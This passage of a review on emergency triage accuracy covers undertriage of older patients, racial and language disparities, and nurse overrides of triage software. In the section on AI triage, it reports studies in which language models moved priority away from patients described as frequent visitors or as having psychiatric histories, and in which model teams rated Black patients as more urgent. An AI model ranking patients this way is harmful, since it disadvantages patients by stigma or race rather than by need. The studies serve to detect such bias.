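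The Swedish study by Ruge and colleagues is much larger, with 639,387 patients at two Stockholm emergency departments. Nurses there used RETTS-A, the most common Swedish scale, which combines vital signs with a list of symptoms. These are the death rates in the highest priority group and in green, the lowest group in the study:

| | Aged 18–59 | Aged 60–79 | Aged 80 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green, died within 7 days | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
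| Green, died within 30 days | 0.06% | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| Red, died within 7 days | 1.3% | 5.8% | 11.7% |
| Red, died within 30 days | 2.2% | 10.5% | 21.2% |

Ruge and colleagues report that the oldest green patients had a 16-fold higher risk of death within 7 days than the youngest, and a 21-fold higher risk within 30 days. These figures are odds ratios, which are close to risk ratios when deaths are this rare, and they are adjusted for sex, complaint, length of stay, ambulance care and hospital admission. With adjustment for sex alone, both ratios are above 50. In the red group, the adjusted ratios are only about 7 and 8.

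The ratios are so high in the green group partly because younger green patients almost never die. In percentage points, age makes a much bigger difference in the red group (19 points at 30 days) than in the green group (under 3 points). The 21-fold figure is therefore weak evidence that triage works worst at the bottom of the scale.

It also doesn't show how many of these patients nurses undertriaged, because old age raises the risk of death whatever triage does. In *Early Rooming Triage* (Zhang, Shy and Genes), a study of 238,457 walk-in visits in New York, people aged 43 and over had about 3.5 times the odds of a severe outcome, such as admission, an operation or death. The oldest Swedish patients had a median age of 87. If one in ten people of that age dies in a given year, which is about right for a rich country, then around 0.9% would die in any 30 days, with or without a hospital visit.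 In the green group 2.9% did, so the excess is roughly two percentage points. Some of those patients probably had an urgent illness that the nurse missed, but others would have died however quickly a doctor saw them.

Waiting can't explain most of the Dutch deaths either. Half of the older patients triaged green in the study by Brouns and colleagues spent 5 minutes or less in the waiting room. A crowded department that kept such patients waiting for four hours might have had more deaths.

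The age gap disappears when undertriage is judged by treatment instead of death. In Sax and colleagues' study of 5.3 million adult visits, nurses undertriaged 3.0% of patients aged 80 and over and 3.3% of those aged 18 to 29, according to the published counts. After adjustment for illness, vital signs and other factors, the oldest group had a 34% lower risk. I don't think this shows that triage is safer for older patients, because the rules for counting undertriage favour them. Older patients usually need at least two kinds of test or treatment, so level 3 is correct almost by default. And an 88-year-old who has declined intensive care and a ventilator will not receive the interventions that would mark level 3 as undertriage. Brouns and colleagues raise the same problem with using intensive care as a standard.

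In the same data, nurses also undertriaged two groups of patients with risk factors already in their charts more often than average. They undertriaged 5.7% of those who had been in intensive care within the past 30 days and 4.7% of those on insulin or similar diabetes drugs, compared with 3.3% overall. Both differences remained after adjustment.

The mortality studies do show that a low-urgency triage level is much less reassuring for an older patient. In Stockholm, about 1 in 35 patients aged 80 and over who were triaged green died within a month, compared with about 1 in 1,700 of those under 60.

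### Differences by race, sex and language

The Kaiser Permanente adult study also has the largest set of figures on race. The percentages below come from its published counts. The last column adjusts for age, illness, vital signs, hospital and other factors.

| Group | Undertriaged | Overtriaged | Adjusted relative risk of undertriage |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 26.0% | 1 (comparison group) |
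| Black | 4.0% | 34.6% | 1.18 |
| Hispanic | 3.3% | 31.0% | 1.01 |
| Asian | 3.1% | 27.8% | 1.01 |
| Men | 3.7% | 29.7% | 1 (comparison group) |
| Women | 3.0% | 28.3% | 0.81 |
| English as primary language | 3.3% | 29.0% | 1 (comparison group) |
| Other primary language | 3.3% | 28.0% | 0.95 |

Nurses undertriaged about 9 more Black patients than White patients per 1,000 visits. The absolute difference is small, but it amounts to around 7,000 people over the 800,984 visits by Black patients. Black men had a 41% higher adjusted risk of undertriage than White women. The paper's discussion also lists Hispanic patients among those with more triage errors, but after adjustment there was practically no difference between them and White patients.

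Black patients were also overtriaged more often, by 8.6 percentage points before adjustment and by 5% in relative terms after it. More errors in both directions suggest that triage is less accurate for Black patients, or that the rules used to measure it are less accurate for them. If nurses simply took Black patients less seriously, undertriage should rise and overtriage should fall.

Men may be undertriaged more often partly because they are more often severely ill. Undertriage as a share of all visits tends to rise with the number of severely ill patients, and in the New York study the odds of a severe outcome were about a fifth lower for women.

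Other large studies mostly agree about Black patients. *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* found that Black children were undertriaged more often than White children. Asian and Hispanic children were too, unlike Asian and Hispanic adults. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) reports that a study of 297,355 visits to a Boston academic emergency department found the same asymmetry as in the Kaiser Permanente adult data.

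An alternative explanation is that patients with poor access to a family doctor bring more minor problems to the emergency department and correctly receive less urgent levels. *Association of Race and Ethnicity With Triage Emergency Severity Index Scores* tests this by looking only at complaints that are often serious. *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage* (Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) did the same for 249,829 visits to seven departments in the northeastern United States. For chest pain, the average ESI level was 2.55 for White patients, 2.62 for Black patients and 2.68 for Hispanic patients (lower is more urgent). The Black–White gap is equivalent to nurses placing 7 in every 100 Black patients one level less urgent. Black patients also received less urgent levels for belly pain, falls and vomiting, but not for shortness of breath.

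The White patients in that study were older, with a median age of 56, compared with 41 for Black patients and 35 for Hispanic patients, which could justify some of the difference. Among patients under 50, the Black–White gap shrank from 0.20 to 0.10 for falls but barely changed for chest pain, so age explains part of the difference for some complaints.

Hoffmann and colleagues found almost no racial difference in undertriage among children with behavioural health problems. The rates were 8.1% for Hispanic, 8.3% for Black and 8.5% for White children. The rate was higher for children whose families preferred Spanish (10.4%) than for those whose families preferred English (8.3%).

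The evidence on language conflicts more than the evidence on race. Joseph and colleagues found that patients with chest pain, belly pain or vomiting were given slightly less urgent triage levels if their primary language was not English, but the Kaiser Permanente adults showed no such disadvantage. Hospitals may differ in how easily nurses can get an interpreter. Joseph and colleagues suggest that working through an interpreter can take up most of the time available for triage, so nurses cut the interview short or rely on whoever is nearby to interpret, and miss details.

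### How unequal testing can hide unequal triage

Most of these studies judge triage by the care that patients later received. If doctors treat two groups differently, that standard is biased. Suppose a nurse assigns 100 Black and 100 White patients to level 4, and 20 in each group are ill enough to need both blood tests and a scan. Doctors order both for all 20 White patients but for only 12 of the Black patients. Under the Kaiser Permanente rules, a level 4 patient who uses more than one resource counts as undertriaged, so the measured undertriage rate would be 20% for White patients and 12% for Black patients, even though the nurse made the same number of mistakes with each group. The other eight Black patients would count as correctly triaged if they got either the blood tests or the scan, and as overtriaged if they got neither.

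Joseph and colleagues cite studies in which doctors ordered fewer scans and painkillers for Black and Hispanic patients, and another in which Black patients waited longer for a room than White patients with the same triage score. If the same happened at Kaiser Permanente, the true racial gap in undertriage is larger than 9 per 1,000, and part of the higher overtriage rate among Black patients reflects care they needed but didn't get.

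But counting resources can also exaggerate undertriage in groups that receive more intensive care for the same complaint. In their own data, Joseph and colleagues found that Black patients with chest pain scored 22% higher than White patients on a billing measure that reflects tests, procedures and the doctor's effort. Patients who did not speak English as their primary language also had more intensive visits for most complaints, perhaps because doctors ordered tests to make up for questions they could not ask. A researcher would need to know a hospital's testing habits before deciding whether to correct its undertriage figures up or down.

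Deaths depend less on doctors' choices, but they are rare and, as the studies of older patients show, a poor measure of urgency. *Racial Differences in Triage for Emergency Department Patients with Subjective Chief Complaints* (Peitzman, Carreras Tartak and colleagues, 2023) instead used patient transfers at a hospital with separate areas for high- and low-acuity patients. It looked at everyone who finished the visit in the high-acuity area and checked who had started there and who had been moved there later. This method detects late corrections without relying on test counts, but it misses undertriaged patients who were never moved.

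A model trained on past admissions has the same problem. If doctors admitted one group less often than its illnesses warranted, the model will learn to predict lower urgency for that group, and it will look accurate when tested against admissions from the same hospital.

### Testing AI triage for the same failures

AI triage could in principle fix some of the errors with older patients, for instance by accounting for a beta blocker listed in the health record. Vague complaints may remain difficult, at least for language models. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested models at five points in the conversation between nurse and patient, and found that evidence beyond the opening complaint did not improve their triage. A triage system needs to update its estimate when an older man who first said "I'm just tired" mentions black stools five minutes later.

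The most direct test of stigma in AI triage is *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information* (2026), which Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern published in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), the researchers used real emergency records from Stanford and from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston to pair patients who had seemed equally ill on arrival. They asked three open-source language models which patient in each pair was more likely to deteriorate and should go first. Given neutral clinical information, all three chose correctly much more often than chance. The researchers then added details such as a psychiatric history or frequent emergency visits and asked again.

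*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports the results of the 221,556 comparisons, which covered 18 kinds of added detail. Describing the patient who later deteriorated as a frequent visitor turned the model's choice away from that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and it caused some harmful changes in every model and dataset. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies turned the choice away in up to 9.5%. More stigmatising wording, such as "17 visits in the past 12 months" instead of "established patient with multiple chronic conditions", caused 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more harmful changes.

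These percentages are the worst results among the models and datasets, so a typical figure would be lower. The models also chose between two patients, whereas a nurse has to rank a whole waiting room. However, the researchers knew which patient had actually got worse, so they could tell when changing a word moved a model away from the sicker patient and made its decision worse. Bias tests commonly lack this information, so a changed answer might only mean that the model used real information in the changed word.

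Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful change in that study. A different experiment found an effect of race, but in the opposite direction to the disparity among nurses. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) describes *Disparity Laundering*, in which Wang, Wang and Yang built twenty teams of language models by combining five open models with four ways of arranging the discussion. They gave the teams cases based on 120 real emergency visits and changed only the description of the patient, for example from "47-year-old male" to "47-year-old Black male". The teams rated the version describing a Black patient as more urgent in 57 of 60 runs, and showed no difference in the other three.

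The two results are compatible. Jarrett and colleagues looked for changes that moved a model away from choosing the patient who deteriorated. If a model treats Black patients as more urgent, adding "Black" to that patient's record makes the model more likely to choose correctly, so their test would not count the change as harm. The change would disadvantage whoever drops below the Black patient in the ranking.

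Such a lean would not reliably correct undertriage by nurses, because it would apply equally to a Black patient with a sprained wrist and one with a heart attack, and nobody set its size to match the gap in human triage. Basu argues that sorting patients is legitimate only insofar as it follows need. On that view, two cases that differ only in the word "Black" should get the same triage level.

*From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) also examined how sex and race jointly affect language models' triage, and concluded that bias was pervasive. It also found that these models handled missing data and unfamiliar patients better than conventional machine learning did, so a hospital may have to weigh that advantage against the bias. The UT Southwestern experiment and *Disparity Laundering* both used open models, and because results differed between models,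 we can't tell from either study how a particular commercial product would behave.

### Overrides can correct a bias or introduce one

Suppose software assigns level 3 to an 84-year-old woman who takes a beta blocker, says she feels weak and has normal vital signs. The nurse sees that she is grey and sweating, learns from her daughter that she was gardening last week, and changes the level to 2. In this case, the nurse's discretion corrects for the unfairness of the software's rules to patients like this woman.

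Suppose two 50-year-old men arrive with the same chest pain, and the software gives both level 3. One describes a crushing pressure that spreads to his arm. The other speaks little English, and his teenage son translates only that it hurts. The nurse moves the first man up to level 2 and leaves the second at level 3, so the override creates a disparity that was not in the software's ratings. A reviewer would probably approve the override, since the first man did need level 2. The nurse's mistake was not moving the second man up too, and that leaves no override in the record to review.

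Both possibilities have some support. In the New York study, a nurse and a clerk assigned patients to an area without vital signs or a detailed chart review, and they did about as well as a statistical model that combined their decision with age and other demographics. Zhang and colleagues infer that the staff were already taking these factors into account. That is encouraging for older patients, whose risk the scales tend to understate.

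The racial differences in the American studies, however, arose under a scale that leaves much to the nurse's judgement. Joseph and colleagues and Sax and colleagues therefore favour more data-driven triage, and the former cite a decision-support system that reduced an existing disparity at one institution. But the nurses in these studies chose the triage level themselves, and they may behave differently when software proposes one first. One department's overrides could also help older patients while disadvantaging patients who need an interpreter, and an overall accuracy figure would not show the two effects separately.

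An override is least likely to help when the nurse and the model share a bias. UT Southwestern notes that staff, too, tend to give lower priority to patients they call "frequent flyers". If a model ranks such a patient too low because the chart shows 17 visits, a nurse who has read the same chart may find the recommendation sensible and accept it.

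## What happened when nurses overrode triage software

Four studies of rule-based triage software in routine use compare the urgency level the software proposed, the level the nurse chose and what later happened to the patient. Three are Dutch studies of telephone triage that use final diagnoses, and one from Montreal uses hospital admissions, intensive care consultations and deaths. The other studies count overrides, measure agreement between nurses, or look at outcomes without comparing the two levels. All the studies are observational, and none randomly assigned which nurses could override the software. Override rates range from 2% to 43%. Nurses mostly raised the urgency level in some places and mostly lowered it in others.

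### Suspected stroke

Erkelens and colleagues studied 1,269 calls about possible stroke symptoms that nine Dutch out-of-hours services received between 2014 and 2016. Researchers who did not know the diagnosis listened to the recordings and noted the urgency level the NTS software generated and the level the nurse acted on. The patients' own general practitioners supplied the final diagnosis. Half the patients (635) had had a stroke or a transient ischaemic attack (TIA), a brief blockage that often comes before a stroke. Another 61 had a different life-threatening condition, such as meningitis or sepsis.

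Nurses overrode the software in 541 calls (42.6%), raising the urgency level for 364 callers and lowering it for 177. Sensitivity rose from 0.72 to 0.86 and specificity fell from 0.48 to 0.40. Of the 696 people who had an urgent condition, about 501 got an adequate level from the software and about 599 from the nurses' final decisions, so the number missed halved from about 195 to about 97. False alarms, meaning callers with no urgent condition who were promised help within an hour, rose from 300 to about 344, which is roughly one more for every two additional urgent patients given an adequate level.

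The study's definitions make this trade-off look slightly better than it was. Help within three hours (U3) counted as adequate for a TIA or minor stroke, while a major stroke needed help within one hour. But giving U3 to a caller with nothing urgent did not count as a false alarm. If a nurse moved ten callers from U4 to U3 and one of them had a TIA, the results would show one more adequately triaged patient and no additional false alarms, even though the service would also have to see the other nine within three hours.

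Erkelens and colleagues conclude that overriding improved safety "without compromising efficiency", because the confidence intervals for the two specificities overlap (0.43 to 0.52 and 0.36 to 0.44). This argument is weak. Comparing intervals suits two separate groups of people, but here each caller had two urgency levels, one from the software and one after any override, and a paired test can detect much smaller changes. The fall of eight percentage points in specificity is very probably real.

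Nurses' upgrades still seem worthwhile despite the false alarms. The paper cites evidence that urgent assessment and early preventive treatment after a TIA or minor stroke can reduce further strokes by up to 80% within three months, whereas most false alarms led only to a home visit or an appointment. However, nobody checked whether the upgraded patients were treated sooner or recovered better, so the benefit is inferred from the urgency level they were given.

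### Shortness of breath

For breathlessness, by contrast, nurses lowered the software's urgency rating more often than they raised it. *Accuracy of urgency allocation in patients with shortness of breath* covers 1,833 adults who called two Dutch centres between September 2020 and August 2021. Nurses overrode the software in 553 calls (30%), lowering the urgency in 325 and raising it in 228.

Of these callers, 305 had a life-threatening condition, most often severe COVID-19, heart failure or a serious flare-up of chronic lung disease. The software had given 170 of them a high urgency level (help within an hour), and after the nurses' overrides, 165 had one. This net increase of five missed patients could easily be chance, and sensitivity was practically unchanged, at 0.56 before and 0.54 after. The overrides also prevented 63 unnecessary urgent responses, reducing false alarms from 596 to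 533 and raising specificity from 0.61 to 0.65.

The net change of five could be the result of nurses moving many more sick patients across the line in both directions. The researchers used McNemar's test, which compares how many patients moved each way, and reported a p-value of 0.458. With a net loss of five, that value fits about 29 patients crossing the line. If this reconstruction is right, nurses raised the levels of about 12 seriously ill callers whom the software had rated too low, and lowered the levels of about 17 whom it had rated correctly.

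The division into high and low also hides an improvement. Of the seriously ill callers whom the software rated too low, 22 were at U5, which means telephone advice only. After the overrides, 13 of the missed callers were at U5, and more than before were at U3, which means seeing a doctor within three hours. That is too long for someone with a blood clot in the lung, but much better than advice to stay at home.

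Even so, about one in eight callers to whom the nurses gave a low final level had a life-threatening condition. The software had given a high level to only 1 of the 14 callers with anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) and 6 of the 16 with a clot in the lung, so the nurses had many chances to improve on its decisions.

### Chest discomfort

Dutch researchers also compared the software's urgency levels with the final levels for 2,023 people who called about chest discomfort between 2014 and 2016, using nearly the same method as for stroke. Of these callers, 285 had a heart attack, unstable angina or another life-threatening condition. Nurses overrode only 13% of the software's levels, and five out of six of these overrides raised the urgency. The overrides increased sensitivity from 0.73 to 0.86, the same final figure as for stroke, and reduced specificity from 0.43 to 0.34. A Utrecht thesis,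 *telephone triage of patients with chest discomfort*, likewise concludes that overruling the software makes telephone triage safer.

The table converts the three sets of results into numbers of patients. The figures come from published counts and rounded percentages, so some could be off by a few patients.

| | Stroke symptoms | Chest discomfort | Shortness of breath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callers | 1,269 | 2,023 | 1,833 |
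| Callers with an urgent condition | 696 (55%) | 285 (14%) | 305 (17%) |
| Levels overridden | 43% | 13% | 30% |
| Share of overrides that were upward | 67% | 83% | 41% |
| Urgent callers missed by the software | 195 | 76 | 135 |
| Urgent callers missed after overrides | 97 | 41 | 140 |
| False alarms from the software | 300 | 999 | 596 |
| False alarms after overrides | 344 | 1,142 | 533 |

For chest discomfort, nurses' overrides identified 35 more patients with urgent conditions but added about 143 false alarms, or about four for each additional patient identified. That ratio is much worse than for stroke, but it doesn't necessarily mean nurses judged chest pain less well. Over half of the stroke callers had an urgent condition, compared with one in seven of the chest callers, so even if nurses had chosen callers to move up at random, they would have been right far more often for stroke.

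### Why the Dutch results differ

The direction of the overrides explains most of the pattern, because of the usual trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. Nurses mostly moved stroke callers up, which tends to raise sensitivity, and breathless callers down, which tends to raise specificity. To find out whether the nurses also chose the right callers to move, we can compare those callers with others picked at random from the same group.

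Among the chest callers whom the software rated low, 9% had an urgent condition. Among the net additional callers rated high after the overrides, 20% did, so the nurses did about twice as well as chance. For stroke, the figures were 42% and 69%, although the lenient treatment of U3 inflates the second one. For breathlessness, 22% of the callers whom the software rated high had a life-threatening condition, compared with 7% (5 of 68) of the net number whom nurses removed from that group. This last comparison rests on very few patients, but it suggests that the nurses also had real information about breathless callers and used it to reduce false alarms rather than to find missed patients.

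It is less clear why they moved breathless callers down, but it may be because strokes are easier to recognise by telephone. The Utrecht thesis describes nurses forming a "mental image" of a caller they can't see, and a relative can describe a drooping face or a limp arm precisely. Breathlessness can be due to panic, a cold or a clot in the lung. The most telling sign a nurse can hear is that the caller can't finish a sentence, and this was already more common among callers the software rated high.

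The breathlessness study took place in the middle of the pandemic, but the pandemic can't be the main reason for the low sensitivity, because triage of breathless callers was already missing about a third of serious cases before COVID-19. *Impact of COVID-19 pandemic on the accuracy of telephone triage of callers* (Spek, Dobbe and colleagues, 2024) compared spring 2019 with spring 2020 in the same region. Calls about breathlessness rose from 1,804 to 2,978. Sensitivity for these callers was 0.64 before the pandemic and 0.60 during it, a difference that could be chance, while specificity rose from 0.56 to 0.64. The pandemic may have made the services more reluctant to give high urgency levels. However, Spek and colleagues did not separate the software's levels from the nurses', so we can't tell from their figures whether overrides caused the change. They also had diagnoses for only 36% of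 callers.

The studies also treated missing information differently. When the final level was unclear, the stroke and chest researchers asked a panel of doctors to decide it, while the breathlessness researchers excluded the patient. If nurses are most likely to skip the paperwork when they are rushing to send an ambulance, excluding these patients removed some of the best upward overrides from the breathlessness study. Its main text doesn't give the number excluded for this reason, so the effect could be trivial, large or somewhere in between.

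I think the difference in illness is a more likely explanation than the pandemic, but we can't tell from these studies because the complaint, the years, the centres and the handling of unclear levels all changed at once. For the same reason, we can't safely use any of the three results to predict how overrides will work for another complaint, such as belly pain.

### Montreal: sicker patients went up

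Davis and colleagues (2022) examined overrides on a larger scale at a Montreal emergency department, where software computed a CTAS level for every adult. According to the summary in Physician's Weekly, nurses changed 19,566 of the software's 229,744 levels (8.5%), mostly to a more urgent one. For the changed visits, the researchers grouped patients once by the computer's level and once by the nurse's, and compared how often each group was admitted, needed an intensive care consultation or died. Compared with patients the computer placed at the same levels, those the nurses placed at levels 1 and 2 had these outcomes at least as often, and those the nurses placed at levels 4 and 5 had them less often.

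This is better evidence than it may seem, because moving patients at random would have made the nurses' low-urgency group look sicker than the computer's. Suppose 5% of the computer's level 4 patients and 20% of its level 3 patients are admitted. If nurses chose patients to move at random, those they raised from 4 to 3 would have an admission rate of 5%, and those they lowered from 3 to 4 would have a rate of 20%. Among the moved patients, the nurses' level 4 group would then be admitted four times as often as the computer's. In Montreal the nurses' low-urgency group was less sick than the computer's, so the nurses must have picked out unusually ill patients to raise, unusually well patients to lower, or both.

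The result doesn't show that the overrides prevented any deaths. Every patient in the comparison was treated under the nurse's level, so we can't tell what would have happened under the computer's. The nurse's level may also have influenced who was admitted. It is less likely to have influenced who died, but the summary describes the comparisons without giving rates, so a reader can't tell how much of the finding depends on deaths.

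The comparison also leaves out the 210,178 visits in which the nurse kept the computer's level. Some of those patients were presumably sicker than their level suggested without anyone noticing. If nurses rarely disagreed with the software, a hospital could have excellent overrides and still miss most of its undertriaged patients. The summary describes nurse and software together as apparently safer than the software alone, which is reasonable, but the evidence covers only the patients whose level nurses changed.

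### Upward and downward overrides

In the stroke and chest studies and in Montreal, nurses mostly moved patients to a more urgent level, as one might expect because undertriage is usually the more dangerous error. But a small study from Edmonton shows that nurses can move patients mostly up or mostly down, even with the same patients and the same software.

Dong, Bullard and colleagues (2007), in *The effect of training on nurse agreement using an electronic triage system*, had two nurses assess each patient with eTRIAGE, a program based on CTAS. The first was the nurse on duty, whose level counted. The second was one of two study nurses, who repeated the assessment without seeing the first result and whose level had no effect on care. The program allowed overrides in both directions and provided for an explanation, such as "impression of higher acuity". These are the overrides for the 1,068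 patients with complete records:

| | Duty nurses | Study nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 24 (2.2%) | 97 (9.1%) |
| Upward | 14 | 27 |
| Downward | 10 | 70 |

The study nurses overrode the program four times as often as the duty nurses did. Nearly three-quarters of the study nurses' overrides were downward, while the duty nurses' were split fairly evenly. The abstract reports that overrides were infrequent, at "approximately 10%", but that figure fits only the study nurses. It is four or five times too high as an estimate of the override rate in ordinary practice at that hospital.

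The researchers discussed the results with the study nurses, and two possible explanations emerged. The duty nurses worked in a crowded department and may not have wanted to take the time to override the program. There were only two study nurses, and they used the program all the time, so they may have felt more confident correcting it. Responsibility may also matter. A study nurse who lowered a patient with chest pain from 2 to 3 took no risk, because the patient's place in the queue stayed the same. In the 89 visits for chest complaints, the duty nurses made no overrides and the study nurses made six.

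More training did not clearly change the duty nurses' behaviour. They made 9 overrides in the first phase and 15 in the second, when a smaller group of experienced volunteers had received extra teaching, but the difference could be due to chance. The study did not track patient outcomes, so we can't tell whether the 70 downward overrides were sensible corrections of an overcautious program or mistakes that would have hurt someone if they had taken effect.

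The best estimate of harm from downward overrides comes from the Dutch breathlessness calls. Nurses moved roughly 17 seriously ill callers out of the high group, about 5% of the 325 downward overrides. This figure leaves out patients whom nurses lowered within the high group, for example from U1 to U2, which means a doctor's visit within an hour instead of an ambulance. It also leaves out the benefit to other callers of keeping doctors and ambulances free.

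### Where nurses may only move patients up

Some systems avoid this problem by forbidding downward overrides. Ontario's eCTAS is the largest example. According to McLeod, 115 emergency departments were using it by February 2020, more than 90% of those in the province. A nurse can give a reason and assign a more urgent level than the software proposes, but not a less urgent one. Ontario's override data therefore can't show how often nurses think the software is too cautious. A nurse who disagrees could still lower the result indirectly by entering a milder pain score or choosing a different complaint, and the record would then show that the nurse agreed with the software.

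In the audit of seven Ontario departments, nurses using eCTAS still gave a more urgent rating than the auditor to 9% of the patients she rated level 4 and nearly 20% of those she rated level 5. McLeod treats these cases as upward overrides of eCTAS and suggests that the program may miss other illnesses or complications in patients with minor complaints. That may be right, but the audit compared the nurse with the auditor, not with the program, so some of the differences could have arisen because the two recorded the same patient's symptoms differently. The level 5 figure is also based on only 71 patients.

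The province-wide results provide little evidence about overrides. *Influence of electronic triage decision-support on hospital admission, left without being seen* (McLeod, 2021) compared six months of visits after eCTAS was introduced with the same six months a year earlier, using 354,176 visits to 31 departments. The time to see a doctor barely changed, and the share of patients who left without being seen rose from 2.8% to 3.0%. Fewer patients were triaged to levels 2 and 3, and more to levels 1 and 4. A larger share of the patients at levels 3 and 4 were admitted.

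This last finding could mean that the program correctly moved down stable patients who later needed a hospital bed for reasons unrelated to urgency. It could also mean that the program rated some sick patients too low and the nurses did not override it. McLeod writes that it remains unknown whether the reclassification was appropriate. To find out, researchers would need both the program's proposed level and the nurse's final level for each of those patients, but the published comparison uses only the final level.

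Swedish ambulance nurses work under a similar one-way rule, and an experiment shows how much they can differ in using it. Deshayes, Andersson Hagiwara and colleagues (2026), in *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS*, gave 34 nurses the same 30 written cases. The nurses assigned each patient a colour using their region's version of the South African scale (SATS), and could then raise it to a more urgent one if they thought it too low.

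Nurses used the override in 199 of 1,010 assessments (19.7%). In some cases no nurse used it, and in one case 25 of the 34 did. The overrides hardly changed how much the nurses agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for many raters at once, was 0.62 before the overrides and 0.60 after them, and the researchers regard anything below 0.67 as poor. Overrides should increase agreement when a scale rates a patient too low and every nurse sees the problem. Some overrides probably did correct a shared problem, but others added disagreement. In one case, 16 nurses moved the patient up and the rest did not, so the patient's priority would have depended on which ambulance came.

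The cases had no official right answers, so the experiment can't show which nurses were correct. The 19.7% is likely higher than it would be in practice, because giving a fictional patient higher priority delays no real patients. I would use the study as evidence that nurses disagree about when to override the software, not as an estimate of how often they do.

### Overrides missing from the record

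All these counts depend on someone recording the override, and in around 20% of the Dutch stroke calls, the final level was unclear because the recording was incomplete. A nurse who hears about a drooping face will probably arrange the ambulance first, and correcting the record afterwards does nothing for that patient.

The error can mislead anyone who later uses the data. Suppose the system shows U3 for a man with a major stroke, but the nurse overrode the software and he got an ambulance in 15 minutes. An audit of the software's records would count him as undertriaged and miss the nurse's override. Across a whole service, nurses would appear to have accepted the software's decisions far more often than they did.

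Almost half of the overrides could be missing from the records. The final level was unclear in around 20% of the 1,269 stroke calls, or about 250 calls, and there were 541 overrides in total. If all the unclear calls were overrides, an analysis based on the records alone would have found an override rate of about 23% instead of 43%. However, some of the unclear stroke calls may not have been overrides. In the chest discomfort study, the final level was unclear in about 15% of calls but only 13% were counted as overrides, so the panel must have decided that the level had not changed in some of the unclear calls.

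The panel's decisions also affect the main result, although its members did not know the diagnosis. If most of the unclear calls were upward overrides, as in the ambulance example, much of the rise in sensitivity from 0.72 to 0.86 depends on the panel's reading of what the nurse meant. *Limited reliability of experts' assessment of telephone triage in primary care patients* (Erkelens, Rutten and colleagues, 2020) found that experts who did not know the outcome had limited reliability when judging whether calls about chest discomfort had been triaged safely. Deciding what a nurse intended is probably easier than deciding whether she was right, particularly when she tells the caller that an ambulance is coming. But there is still reason to treat the 0.86 as less certain than its confidence interval (0.83 to 0.89) suggests.

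Studies based on electronic records alone can't make this correction. *Performance of the Dutch Triage standard in managing fever in children* found that nurses had overruled 1,722 of 22,089 urgency levels (7.8%) at 18 out-of-hours centres in 2015 and 2016. No researcher listened to the calls, so the true rate could be well above 7.8%. Nurses may also disagree with the software less about feverish children than about possible strokes. The paper doesn't report how many of the overrides were upward.

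The study detected no difference in how well the urgency level predicted referral to hospital between cases where a nurse had changed the level and cases where it was left alone. This is mildly reassuring, because careless changes should have made the level a worse predictor. But the researchers did not compare the nurse's level with the one it replaced, so the result can't show that the overrides improved anything. The most urgent children are also underrepresented, because the study includes only children who had a consultation with an out-of-hours doctor, and the most urgent cases often bypass that consultation. If a nurse correctly moved a child up to U1 and an ambulance took the child straight to hospital, the override would probably not be in the data.

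The record can also contain overrides that involve no disagreement about the patient. Southern Health told its nurses that the triage software did not yet include new complaints and modifiers from the revised Canadian guidelines. Until an update due in September, nurses had to override the program manually to apply a new modifier. A count of that summer's overrides would make nurses appear to reject the software's level often, when many were only applying the current edition of the scale it was supposed to follow.

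## What happened when nurses disagreed with AI triage

Hardly any studies of AI triage have compared the level the system proposed with the level the nurse chose and then checked what happened to the patient, as the best studies of rule-based software did. The closest, a study of three emergency departments in the northeastern United States, compared nurses who usually agreed with a learned risk model to nurses who often disagreed with it. Other recent studies compare a model's accuracy with that of nurses who never saw its output, or compare one whole triage system with another.

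### From past visits to a proposed level

The model in the American study is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree learns from a different random sample of past visits and sorts a new patient with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the pulse is above a certain value. The model averages the trees' outputs to produce a probability.

The software that Levin, Steinhart and colleagues describe in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* uses the patient's age, sex, mode of arrival, five vital signs, chief complaint and active medical problems. From these it estimates the risk of critical care (death in hospital or admission to intensive care), emergency surgery and admission to hospital. Each hospital has its own version of the model.

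Cut-offs turn these risks into a level. If the risk of critical care or surgery is high enough, the software proposes level 1 or 2. Otherwise the probability of admission decides between levels 3, 4 and 5. Suppose the model gives the woman with belly pain a 4% risk of surgery, a 3% risk of critical care and a 40% chance of admission. With a cut-off of 5% for level 2 she would get level 3, and with a cut-off of 4% she would get level 2, although nothing about her or the model has changed. (These numbers are invented.)

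The proposed level appears within seconds on the nurse's triage screen, with reasons in plain sentences. The reasons come from Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs that produced it. For this woman they might be her age and her pulse. They show which inputs influenced the prediction, but not whether it is right for this patient. The nurse says whether she agrees and enters her own level, which can differ from the software's.

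The model's inputs do not include the pain score, alertness, medicines or how the patient looks. The woman's week in intensive care would count only if the illness that put her there were still on her problem list. A nurse who moves her up because she is grey and sweating is using information that was not available to the model. That override is more likely to improve on the software than moving her down because a pulse of 104 seems unremarkable, since her pulse is already one of the model's inputs.

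### Three departments before and after the tool

Taylor and colleagues published the main results in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (NEJM AI, 2025). They compared visits in the 180 days before each department adopted the tool with visits in the 180 days after, 174,648 in total. The counts below come from Levin and colleagues' later economic analysis of the same visits. The figures for levels 1 and 2 are the total minus the other levels.

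| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| Level 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| Critical-care patients given level 1 or 2 | 78.8% | 83.1% |

Nurses using the tool missed about a fifth fewer of the patients who later needed critical care. The miss rate for patients who needed emergency surgery did not change, perhaps because someone with early appendicitis can have nearly normal vital signs and has not yet had a scan at triage.

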